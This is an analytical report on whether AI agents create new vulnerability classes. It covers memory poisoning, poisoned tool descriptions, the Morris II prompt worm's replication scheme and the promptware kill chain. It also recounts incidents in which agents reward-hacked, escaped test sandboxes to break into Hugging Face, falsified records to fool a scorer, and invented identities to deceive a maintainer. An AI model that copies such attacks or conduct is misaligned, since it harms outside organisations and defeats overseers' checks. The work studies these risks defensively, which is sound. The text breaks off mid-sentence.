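A model without stored memory can't carry an instruction from one session to the next, but a chatbot with a memory feature can, as the attack on the ChatGPT app showed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. Hostile text in a stored email or document takes effect only when the application retrieves that item, while hostile text in a memory that the application adds to every conversation returns each time.

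Even a model that always refused to take lasting instructions from a stranger's email might save a false fact from it, such as a supplier's supposed new bank account, and rely on it a month later. This weakens the best argument against treating memory poisoning as new, which is that it is prompt injection with a delay. Ordinary databases can also hold false records, but with agent memory, the agent selects what to store and may later treat a stranger's claim as trusted information.

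### Instructions in a tool's description

An agent learns what a tool does from a description, usually a few sentences of plain English. If the tool comes from a third party, so does the description. An attack through the description works only if the agent loads it and a user or company installs a malicious or compromised tool.

Suppose a firm gives its agent a currency converter whose description explains how to convert dollars into euros, but also says that the agent must send a copy of every invoice to a certain address. The harness puts this description into the model's input, along with the description of the firm's trusted email tool. When a clerk later asks the agent to send an invoice, the model may also send a copy to that address, even if the converter is not being used. Microsoft lists this kind of attack, in which a malicious server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones, among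 the abuses of MCP.

Even a model that read tool descriptions perfectly would not fully solve the problem. A description is supposed to guide the agent, so a model that ignored all of its guidance could not use the tool properly. The agent needs some way to limit each description's influence to the tool it describes. Tool descriptions therefore support the view that agents create a new class of vulnerability more strongly than memory poisoning does.

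The closest older problem is the compromised software supply chain, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a component that other developers install. Microsoft argues that the agent version is novel because the attack uses natural-language instructions and doesn't alter any program file. But if prompts act as code, as Li and colleagues argue, a malicious tool description is also malicious code from a supplier. Microsoft itself advises treating tool descriptions as code.

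A text-only model has no tool descriptions to poison, but its developer could still install a hostile prompt template, which Microsoft counts as part of the same supply chain. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) want researchers to specify what an attacker has poisoned, because "poisoning" can refer to training data, document collections, tool descriptions or memories.

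Attackers have already targeted these supply chains. Microsoft cites 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace and 99 entries for MCP-related software in the public catalogue of security flaws in 2025. Neither figure measures how common hidden instructions are. Some of the plugins were password stealers posing as trading bots, a much older kind of attack.

### False claims of authority between agents

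This attack requires at least two agents with different permissions, one of which accepts the other's claims about its identity or authority without checking them. In a shop, for example, one agent might read customers' emails, another issue refunds, and a third, the orchestrator, assign the work. An attacker could use an injected message to make the email agent report that the finance manager has approved a $4,000 refund. If the orchestrator accepts the claim without checking it, it tells the refund agent to pay.

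Li and colleagues note that one agent can prompt another to act without making an explicit request. Agents often share files or memory, and something one agent leaves there can trigger an action by another, with no clear record of who authorised the action. A firm may then struggle to tell which agent was responsible.

The attacker used prompt injection to gain control of the email agent, but could instead have, for example, run an agent that the shop's system talks to. The orchestrator would then receive a lie through a channel meant for such reports. An orchestrator that never confused data with instructions could still believe the lie if it didn't check the claim.

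Both groups of researchers concede that this kind of vulnerability was known before AI agents. Li and colleagues refer to "classic confused-deputy vulnerabilities", and Microsoft says the pattern "mirrors confused deputy problems in traditional software", with natural language in place of system calls. The refund agent, like Hardy's compiler, uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

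The confused deputy was a known problem in 1988, decades before language models were used as agents, so the flaw is not new to computer security. That doesn't make it an amplified weakness of language models, because a flaw can be old in computing and still be absent from a model used only for text.

People can lie to chatbots too, which partly supports the view that agents amplify known weaknesses. A user who falsely claims to be a doctor, for example, may get an answer that the model would otherwise withhold. But a chatbot working alone has no second agent whose permissions the liar can use.

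### Attacks through the screen

Some agents operate a computer the way a person does. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the software sends a new screenshot. An attacker who controls a web page or image can include text too small for a person to read, or place buttons outside the visible part of the window. The user sees nothing wrong, but the agent may follow the hidden text.

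Microsoft's claim that these agents introduce attack surfaces with "no analogue in earlier AI security work" is too strong for hidden text. Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration from October 2023 in which text hidden in an image manipulated the answers of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images. The attack required the model to read images but not to take actions, so a text-only model and an agent without access to images would both be immune to it.

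Hidden text is an injection in another format, and a perfect reader would ignore it. A misleading button is harder to classify as prompt injection, because an agent might click a "buy" button disguised as "close" without having read any instruction. But web designers have used such tricks on people for years, and Microsoft acknowledges that screen agents expose models to attacks that previously targeted humans. Screen attacks are therefore weaker evidence for a new class of vulnerability than tool descriptions or false claims of authority are.

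### Contaminating a long session

During a long task, an attacker can plant something early that biases the agent's later decisions. The attack works best when safety checks examine each step separately, since no single step needs to look suspicious.

Suppose an agent spends an afternoon comparing suppliers. Early on, it reads a false claim on a web page that all reputable firms hold a certain certificate, which only the attacker's firm has. The agent records the certificate as a requirement, later removes the firms that lack it, and recommends the attacker's firm. None of the pages contained instructions for the agent, and each step follows sensibly from the last. By the end, the agent is relying on its own notes more than on the page where the error began.

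Microsoft's testers found this kind of attack highly effective. A defender has to examine the whole session to detect it, which most of the systems they tested could not do.

A text-only chatbot can be attacked in a similar way. In some jailbreaks, the user leads the model towards a forbidden answer over many messages, none of which would trigger a refusal by itself. That attacker has to keep the conversation going, whereas the attacker in the supplier example writes one page and the agent carries out the remaining steps. An agent that never confused instructions with data could make the same mistake, so the attack doesn't need prompt injection, but it does exploit the model's readiness to believe what it reads. That readiness can count as a known weakness under the amplification view if the view isn't limited to confusing instructions with data.

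### Injections that spread

An injection can also contain instructions for the agent to pass it on, so that it spreads like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an example called Morris II, named after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

The targets were email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searching a database for relevant documents and giving them to the model before it writes. The attack requires an assistant that automatically adds incoming messages to that database, uses retrieved messages when writing new ones, and exchanges mail with other assistants of the same kind. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email.

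The email has three working parts: a jailbreak *j*, an instruction *r* to reproduce the text, and a malicious task *m*. If G is the model and ‖ means "followed by", the researchers' condition for a self-replicating prompt is, in simplified form:

```
G(harmless text ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m)  →  new harmless text ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p
```

Here *p* is the result of the malicious task, such as private information taken from other emails. The output also repeats *j*, *r* and *m*, which lets the attack spread. The first assistant stores the hostile email and later retrieves it while writing to someone else. It copies the three parts into the new message, and the recipient's assistant then stores them.

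Cohen and colleagues tested the worm in a laboratory, on an assistant they wrote themselves and emails from the energy company Enron. The worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this proves the worm is feasible, but that nobody in the study observed one spreading through public email. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the recipient need not open a link or attachment, but the assistant still has to store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

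An attack that spreads between assistants keeps growing only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average, a threshold that a single injection lacks. Suppose every recipient uses a vulnerable assistant, each email goes to someone new, and 20% of the emails cause an infection. An infected assistant that sends eight emails before someone cleans it will infect 1.6 others on average, so the outbreak grows. If a better model halves the worm's success rate, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. If only one recipient in ten uses a vulnerable assistant, the original worm would need more than 50 emails from each infected assistant to keep growing. The danger therefore depends on how many recipients use vulnerable assistants and how many emails each infected assistant sends, as well as on how often an injection succeeds against one model.

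Many researchers regard such worms as prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues had already made their mock assistant send an injection to a user's contacts in 2023. Schneier (2024), in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, called Morris II "a natural extension of prompt injection", and Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* traced it to the same overlap of data and control that made computers vulnerable in 1988. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) classifies both worms and injections passed between cooperating agents as prompt injections. Even Cohen and colleagues describe their worm as amplifying an attack on one application's database to a whole network.

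Their defence supports the opposite conclusion. It compares the model's input with its output and flags an email if too much of the input reappears. In their tests, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless messages. It blocks the copying, a separate condition for the worm to spread, without stopping the model from following the injection.

Later work moved from email assistants to general-purpose agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a prompt that spreads between OpenClaw agents. It claims that earlier attacks of this kind stopped after a single hop, which seems to conflict with Morris II, since Cohen and colleagues measured how the number of hops affected their worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports an attack that crosses between different agent frameworks through files that remain on disk. These worms need both a model that obeys hostile text and an agent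 that can write the text where another agent will read it.

Schneier later co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which argues that prompt injection has developed into "promptware", a new class of mechanism for running malware. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack. In this one, the attacker gets text into the model's input, overcomes the model's refusals, explores the system, makes the attack persist, establishes remote control, spreads to other systems and does the intended damage.

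Brodt and colleagues applied this list to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The researchers selected prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, and only three were from 2023. The cases show that longer attacks on real products are possible, but they don't measure how often criminals carry them out.

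Brodt and colleagues call promptware a new class of malware because of what an attacker can now do after the injection. They do not claim that the underlying vulnerability is new, and they attribute promptware to the same kind of root cause as SQL injection.

An attacker's remote control of a model can depend heavily on the system around it. In October 2024 a demonstration called ZombAI planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a page on GitHub. The attacker could change the commands at any time without injecting the model again. Only two of the 36 cases achieved remote control through prompts alone. ZombAI needed a model that would follow the planted text, a memory that kept it and a web connection that delivered new commands. Removing any one of the three would have ended the attacker's control.

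## The case that the agent itself belongs in the threat model

The third view concerns harm from an uncompromised agent, one that no attacker has hijacked and no user is misusing. Such an agent may follow its instructions as it understands them, use only the access it has, and still do something its operator would have forbidden. Prompt injections, poisoned tool descriptions and worms all need someone to write the hostile text, but this kind of harm does not. A threat model that lists only outside attackers and dishonest users would therefore omit it.

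Anthropic argued for this view in its March 2026 reply to the US consultation, calling harm from the agent itself "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions. The government had already raised the subject in its January notice, which MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, quotes on the risk from the behaviour of "uncompromised models". According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, the government also said in the notice that models can do harm without malicious input, through specification gaming or misaligned goals.

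### Harm without an attacker

In one of three invented examples in Anthropic's filing, a user tells an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. If the mailbox holds 400 emails from the last month and 300 from that person, with 20 in both groups, the user loses 680 emails instead of 20. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one, so it is hard to say that anything malfunctioned.

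In another example, an agent has access to a calendar but not to email. It finds that it can send someone a message by writing it in the description of a one-on-one meeting. Perhaps the administrator withheld email to stop the agent contacting people, or perhaps nobody has set it up yet, in which case the workaround is welcome. Anthropic points out that the agent often can't see the context that would show which explanation is right.

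In the last example, an agent barred from the human resources system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Suppose a budget allots $300,000 to the salaries of a team of three, and the storage holds offer letters to two of them for $90,000 and $100,000. The agent can work out that the third person earns $110,000 after opening only files it was allowed to read.

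A 2014 US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident mainly as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". These terms mean, respectively, that only permitted people can read the information, that nobody improperly alters it, and that its users can get it when they need it. Anthropic argues that its examples fit neither part of the definition. The user granted access to the calendar and the agent used it, so the agent arguably had lawful authority. The relayed message left the calendar's data intact, and the harm came from someone receiving the message. The salary example involves no technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent had permission to read every document.

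The point about authority is stronger than the point about confidentiality, integrity and availability, because deleting 660 emails that the user wanted to keep is plainly a loss of availability. Anthropic qualifies even the point about authority with "arguably", since permission to use a calendar for scheduling may not extend to sending messages through it. The 2014 law also counts violations of security and acceptable-use policies as incidents, which Anthropic doesn't mention. An employer could therefore treat the salary example as an incident, but only if it already had a rule against working out colleagues' pay.

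### Specification gaming

An agent can also understand its task well enough and still do the wrong thing. In specification gaming, a system satisfies its goal as written or measured, but in a way that the person who set the goal didn't want. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls unsanctioned actions of this sort "genie behavior."

Training can encourage an agent to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The program can reward only what it measures, so a model can score well by cheating, which OpenAI calls reward hacking. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. The copy matched, so the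 agent received a reward and training reinforced the cheating.

In another task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time. When a task is impossible by the intended method, only shortcuts can earn a reward. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. It also wants agents to find some shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones.

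### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must write a working attack on a given software vulnerability and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

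OpenAI had given agents a shared login to an internal software repository so that they could install packages. In May, during training, some agents used the login to leave notes for one another, which was within their permissions and didn't exploit any vulnerability. By July, agents had exploited flaws in the repository to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' publicly exposed credentials, used them to get into Hugging Face's production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

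*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read this material and warn that the tools were often unreliable.

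Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI's report describes agents looking online for solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to help them get around this check, which the scorer didn't perform.

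METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. They believed the board's research into cheating would be widely useful, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This behaviour goes beyond the simplest account of specification gaming, in which each agent pursues only its own score.

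Messages from other agents also make it harder to call the agents "uncompromised". OpenAI lists these messages among the causes because they drew agents away from their assigned goals. No human attacker wrote them, but an agent that joined after reading one was responding to untrusted text, much as it would in a prompt injection. That can't explain the behavior of the agents that started the board.

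### Two other sets of tests

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional network and find a flag. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

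Three organisations were affected, each by a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain shared the name of the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four of these runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
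- An internal test model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

A false belief explains much of this behaviour, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The Opus runs show that correcting the belief doesn't always stop the attack. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

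The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other models took none in their 44 runs.

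In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to.

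The 21 per cent is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agents believed they were dealing with real people.

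### Inside and outside permissions

Anthropic's filing describes an agent that causes harm within its permissions. The laboratory incidents mostly involve agents that exceeded theirs.

| Case | Access the agent had | What it did | Within its permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invented examples | A mailbox, a calendar or shared documents | Deleted too much, relayed a message or inferred salaries | Yes |
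| Notes between OpenAI's agents in May | A shared login for installing software | Left messages for other agents | The login allowed it, but OpenAI hadn't intended it |
| Hugging Face intrusion | A test environment meant to be isolated | Reached the internet and broke into a company | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Internet access, by mistake | Broke into three organisations' systems | No, because the organisations hadn't agreed |
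| AISI's tests | Internet access, on purpose | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people | No, because AISI had allowed internet use but not these actions |

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the usual definition of an incident because agents breached confidentiality by taking private code without the owner's authority. The 2026 incidents are therefore strong evidence that uncompromised agents can harm outsiders, but they only weakly support Anthropic's claim that security lacks a vocabulary for such harm.

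The notes in the repository come closest to a real case of agents causing harm while acting within their permissions. The notes did little damage on their own, but agents later coordinated an attack using the same method of communication. A monitor that looked only for forbidden actions could have missed the notes.

### Reliability, alignment or security

Critics can object that a security threat needs an adversary. An agent that misunderstands an instruction is unreliable, and one that pursues the wrong goal is misaligned, meaning its behaviour doesn't match what its developers intended. On this argument, the right remedies are backups, testing and better training, and including such failures in a threat model only causes confusion.

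That is persuasive for the deleted emails. A backup restores them whatever the reason for the deletion, and an agent that has merely misread an instruction won't look for a way around the backup. It is less persuasive when an agent searches for weaknesses. If failures happen by chance, two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will fail together once in 10,000. That calculation is useless for an agent that keeps trying until it finds a gap in each safeguard. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer.

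The victim of an intrusion also has to do the same work whether or not the intruder is malicious. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. An intrusion like this can be both an alignment failure at the company that built the agent and a security failure at the company it enters. OpenAI says that such agent behaviour doesn't always fit traditional safety or security categories, and has since planned changes to how it trains and isolates models.

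### The insider comparison

Organisations have long planned for employees who misuse legitimate access. They limit what each person can reach, keep logs and require a second person to approve sensitive actions. If an agent is simply another insider, it does not create a new class of vulnerability.

Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He accepts the comparison but argues that an agent, which he calls a "synthetic insider threat", is harder to catch than a person. Colleagues can't notice changes in its social behaviour, as they might with a person. It can accumulate data and credentials through steps that are each permitted. The reasoning that makes it useful in a complicated organisation could also help it work out what the organisation monitors for.

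The incidents partly support him. METR found falsified records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined. But the attempts it saw were aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, and the agents often described them openly in their reasoning.

Mallah also claims that a misaligned agent with legitimate access can remain "entirely invisible" to conventional detection. That goes further than the evidence from these incidents. An ordinary monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its network on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of an alert about unusual network traffic. But the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. These agents had exceeded their permissions, which gave monitors something to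 detect. An agent that stayed within its permissions, as in Mallah's scenario, would be harder to spot.

A dishonest employee has to find accomplices, but Mallah warns that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. Of 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. These agents had already been using a board largely devoted to cheating, so the rate doesn't apply to agents in general. Still, few plans for insider threats assume that so large a share of any group will take part.

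### Laboratory conditions

The tests differed from ordinary use because the developers had removed safeguards and asked the agents to hack something, and some of the tasks were impossible. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some set-ups. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

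The hundredfold reduction is a good reason not to apply the laboratory rates to commercial products. But OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and without the starting rate they don't show how much risk remains. If the rate fell from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent, a company that ran a million equally difficult tasks would still expect 500 compromises.

Some of the evidence comes from outside hacking tests. On 8 May, in a training run, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online files, but it had no internet access. It tried to get access by attacking the software repository, and failed. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, and a missing file is a common problem in office work. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated the intentions of developers or users. These incidents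 make it harder to dismiss the July cases as isolated, though a count doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

Agents also work with real systems inside laboratories. AISI concludes that harm can come from "capable agents operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting" as well as from people who misuse public models. A test harmed Hugging Face, which was not involved in it.

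### Ordinary errors with larger effects

Supporters of the amplification view can accept all of these incidents and deny that they involve anything new. Language models have always misread instructions. A chatbot asked which emails to delete could produce the same wrong list, and the user would see 680 emails where he expected 20. The only difference is that the agent deletes them. A chatbot given the budget and the offer letters could find a salary by the same subtraction, although the agent gathers the documents itself. Specification gaming isn't unique to agents either. OpenAI says reward hacking is present in all current frontier language models, and one form of it, persuading a model that grades answers, requires only text.

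The calendar message and the intrusions fit this account less well. A model without tools might suggest a workaround, but it can't try one, see how it fails and use the result to choose another. OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment over many attempts and shared what they learned. That process depends on the loop of action and feedback that makes a model an agent.

The third view can be right even if the amplification view is right about the cause. A threat model has to list possible sources of harm, and an agent can be one even if its mistakes are familiar. A firm that lets an agent pay invoices needs to consider what the agent might do without an attacker. Some precautions against hijacking will help, since a $500 payment limit applies whether the request came from an attacker or a misreading. But such a limit would not have stopped the agent in Anthropic's example from working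 out the salaries, because it used only documents that its employer had allowed it to read.

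## What counts as a new class of vulnerability

Supporters of the amplification view and the new-class view can agree on every fact about a poisoned tool description and still disagree about whether it is new. The first group emphasizes that the model follows the hostile text for the same reason a chatbot would, while the second emphasizes that the text arrived through a channel a chatbot doesn't have. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to define a "class" of vulnerability.

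### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities, techniques and failures

A weakness is a type of mistake in design or code, such as building a database command out of a visitor's text. A vulnerability is a particular place where an attacker can exploit such a mistake, for example the search box on one shop's website. Publicly recorded vulnerabilities usually have a CVE number. An attack technique is something the attacker does, such as typing a command into the search box. A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, such as losing its customer records, and it may not involve an attacker.

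Lists of threats to agents mix up vulnerabilities, attack techniques, attack stages and failure modes. Microsoft's taxonomy lists failure modes, while Brodt and colleagues' kill chain lists attack stages. The Morris II worm could be a new technique that exploits an old weakness. An agent misreading a request and deleting the wrong emails is a failure mode, but arguably not a vulnerability, because nobody exploited anything. Li and colleagues nevertheless count such accidents as violations of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

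Even the term "prompt injection" is ambiguous. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses managed by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the weakness as *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The entry includes "prompt injection" only as an alternative, "attack-oriented" term, which also covers attacks that exploit other weaknesses.

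### How CWE sorts weaknesses

CWE has four levels, from the most abstract to the most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. A class specifies one or two of five dimensions (behaviour, property, technology, language and resource), a base two or three, and a variant three to five. Prompt injection (CWE-1427) is a base, and in the January 2026 version its parent is a class called command injection (CWE-77). In CWE's terms, prompt injection is therefore a specific form of an old class. This doesn't settle the dispute, because security researchers use "class" more loosely. Most would call cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, a class, but CWE lists it as a base.

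MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that version 5.0 of CWE renamed "categories" as "groupings" because users kept confusing categories with classes.

Some vulnerabilities need several weaknesses. MITRE calls them a chain if one weakness leads to the next, or a composite if all must be present at once. In one example under CWE-1427, a library uses a language model to write database queries. Injected text makes the library run the attacker's Python code, so MITRE records a chain from prompt injection to code injection. People who argue that agents create a new class of vulnerability rely heavily on combinations like this. A combination can be dangerous when neither part is dangerous alone, but MITRE can record it without adding a new weakness to CWE.

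The confused deputy also has an entry, MITRE's *CWE-441*. It covers a product that passes on a request without preserving its original source, so the product itself appears to have made the request. This fits the refund agent that pays because another agent falsely reported an approval. But MITRE adds that the confused deputy is arguably fundamental to most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker. In SQL injection, for instance, the attacker makes a program misuse its permission to access the database. If the class is that broad, putting agent hijacking in it reveals little about whether agents have introduced anything new.

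CWE has added little about agents. The CWE Program (2025) announced one new AI weakness that September, which concerns badly chosen settings for running a model. Version 4.20, released in April 2026, added no weaknesses but collected the existing ones relevant to AI in MITRE's *CWE VIEW*. Of the 17 it lists, 13 are general software weaknesses and four apply only to AI:

- failing to handle inputs designed to fool a recognition system
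- failing to check a generative model's output
- prompt injection
- insecure model settings

None of the four is specific to agents. "Excessive agency", a common term for giving an agent too much power, is another name for CWE-250, which covers software that runs with unnecessary privileges. According to that entry, the excess privilege "creates new weaknesses or amplifies the consequences of other weaknesses", which is consistent with both sides of the dispute.

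OWASP classifies flaws differently. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency has its own entry, ranked third, on the 2026 list. A separate OWASP list for agents includes memory poisoning, according to Brownpipe's *Nova classificação de vulnerabilidades expõe riscos de segurança em agentes de IA*. A flaw can therefore have its own entry in one catalogue and be missing from another.

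CWE is also still changing. MITRE acknowledged in version 4.20 that it was hard to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. Version 5.0, dated 28 October 2026, added 16 weaknesses, so a weakness missing from version 4.20 may now be listed.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025, David C, writing for the Centre, thought the comparison was dangerous because it could lead developers to expect the same kind of fix.

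Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The visitor's text can only fill the gap. The fix doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording one.

David C compares this with a recruitment system that tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the candidate's CV. The candidate has hidden an instruction in it to approve them for interview. The developer can mark where the CV begins and ends, or train the model to favour instructions outside it. These measures can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they can't rule it out as a parameterised query rules out SQL injection, because the model still reads the developer's instruction and the CV as one stream of text. David C is especially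 wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

MITRE is more optimistic and rates cleaning users' input as highly effective against prompt injection. In its example, a program prompts a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, whose numbers a visitor enters. An attacker adds an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. The program can stop this by rejecting anything except "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because entry numbers have a fixed form, so the same kind of check wouldn't work on a CV or an email.

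MITRE classifies prompt injection as a type of command injection, while David C prefers to compare it to a confused deputy.

David C calls prompt injection a "new class" of vulnerability in AI applications. His argument supports that claim, but it doesn't show that agents add another class. Separating instructions from data is just as hard in a recruitment system that only has to produce a score as in an agent with fifty tools, so supporters of the amplification view can accept his whole argument.

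Developers also don't always use the fixes available for a vulnerability. David C says SQL injection is now rare on websites after a decade of damaging attacks. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* lists it second. Some of the difference may be because the ranking covers all kinds of software and reflects how severe the recorded vulnerabilities are as well as how common.

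### Vulnerabilities that need a language model

Another approach is to count how many recorded vulnerabilities depend on a language model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) did this for open-source AI software in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They define an "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerability as one triggered by a language model's action. The attack must pass through something the model writes, a decision it makes, or the way other software handles its output. An "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerability also occurs in software that uses language models, but the attack doesn't need the model.

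The researchers found 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 software components from Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five researchers reviewed the records by hand. They classified 41 (1.4 per cent) as LLM-in-the-loop and 75 as LLM-ecosystem, and judged the rest unrelated to language models. Most recorded flaws in this software are conventional. But databases of software flaws are poor at capturing weaknesses in the models themselves, so these figures don't show that most attacks on agents are conventional.

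Most of the 41 don't need an agent either, since 34 of them could occur in a program that calls a model only once. In 20 of those, the software runs code the model wrote, and in seven it runs a database query the model wrote. Four involve displaying the model's output unsafely, and three involve errors in parsing it. Only the other seven of the 41 depend on the model choosing a tool or deciding what to send to it. CWE's existing entries for injection and code execution cover about two-thirds of the 41.

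Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI repair tools could fix the vulnerabilities. They paired five tools with four models each, making 20 combinations. A patch had to block several versions of the attack without breaking the software's normal functions. On average, the combinations fixed 25.8 per cent of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and about 36.6 per cent of the LLM-ecosystem ones.

Part of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. Before any adjustment, the odds of fixing an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability were 0.58 times the odds of fixing an LLM-ecosystem one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). After the researchers adjusted for severity, programming language and their other chosen factors together, the ratio rose to 0.78, but they give no interval for it. Success also varied by type of flaw. One of the best combinations fixed 15 of the 20 code-execution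 flaws but only two of the seven that involved choosing or using tools.

A failed repair to LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, shows why these flaws were difficult to fix. LlamaIndex passed queries written by a model straight to a SQLite database, so an attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the machine (CVE-2024-12911). A repair tool's fix was to block dangerous words such as "attach", but this also blocked harmless queries. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a control built into SQLite that blocks the dangerous action however the query is worded.

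To test the patches, Ma and colleagues replayed predetermined malicious outputs. They could reproduce the downstream flaw without running a model because the remaining mistake was in the software that trusted the output. The software's developers had produced working patches for all 41 vulnerabilities. These patches stop malicious output from doing harm, but the model can still produce it.

### Four tests of novelty

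People who call an agent vulnerability new may be relying on any of four tests:

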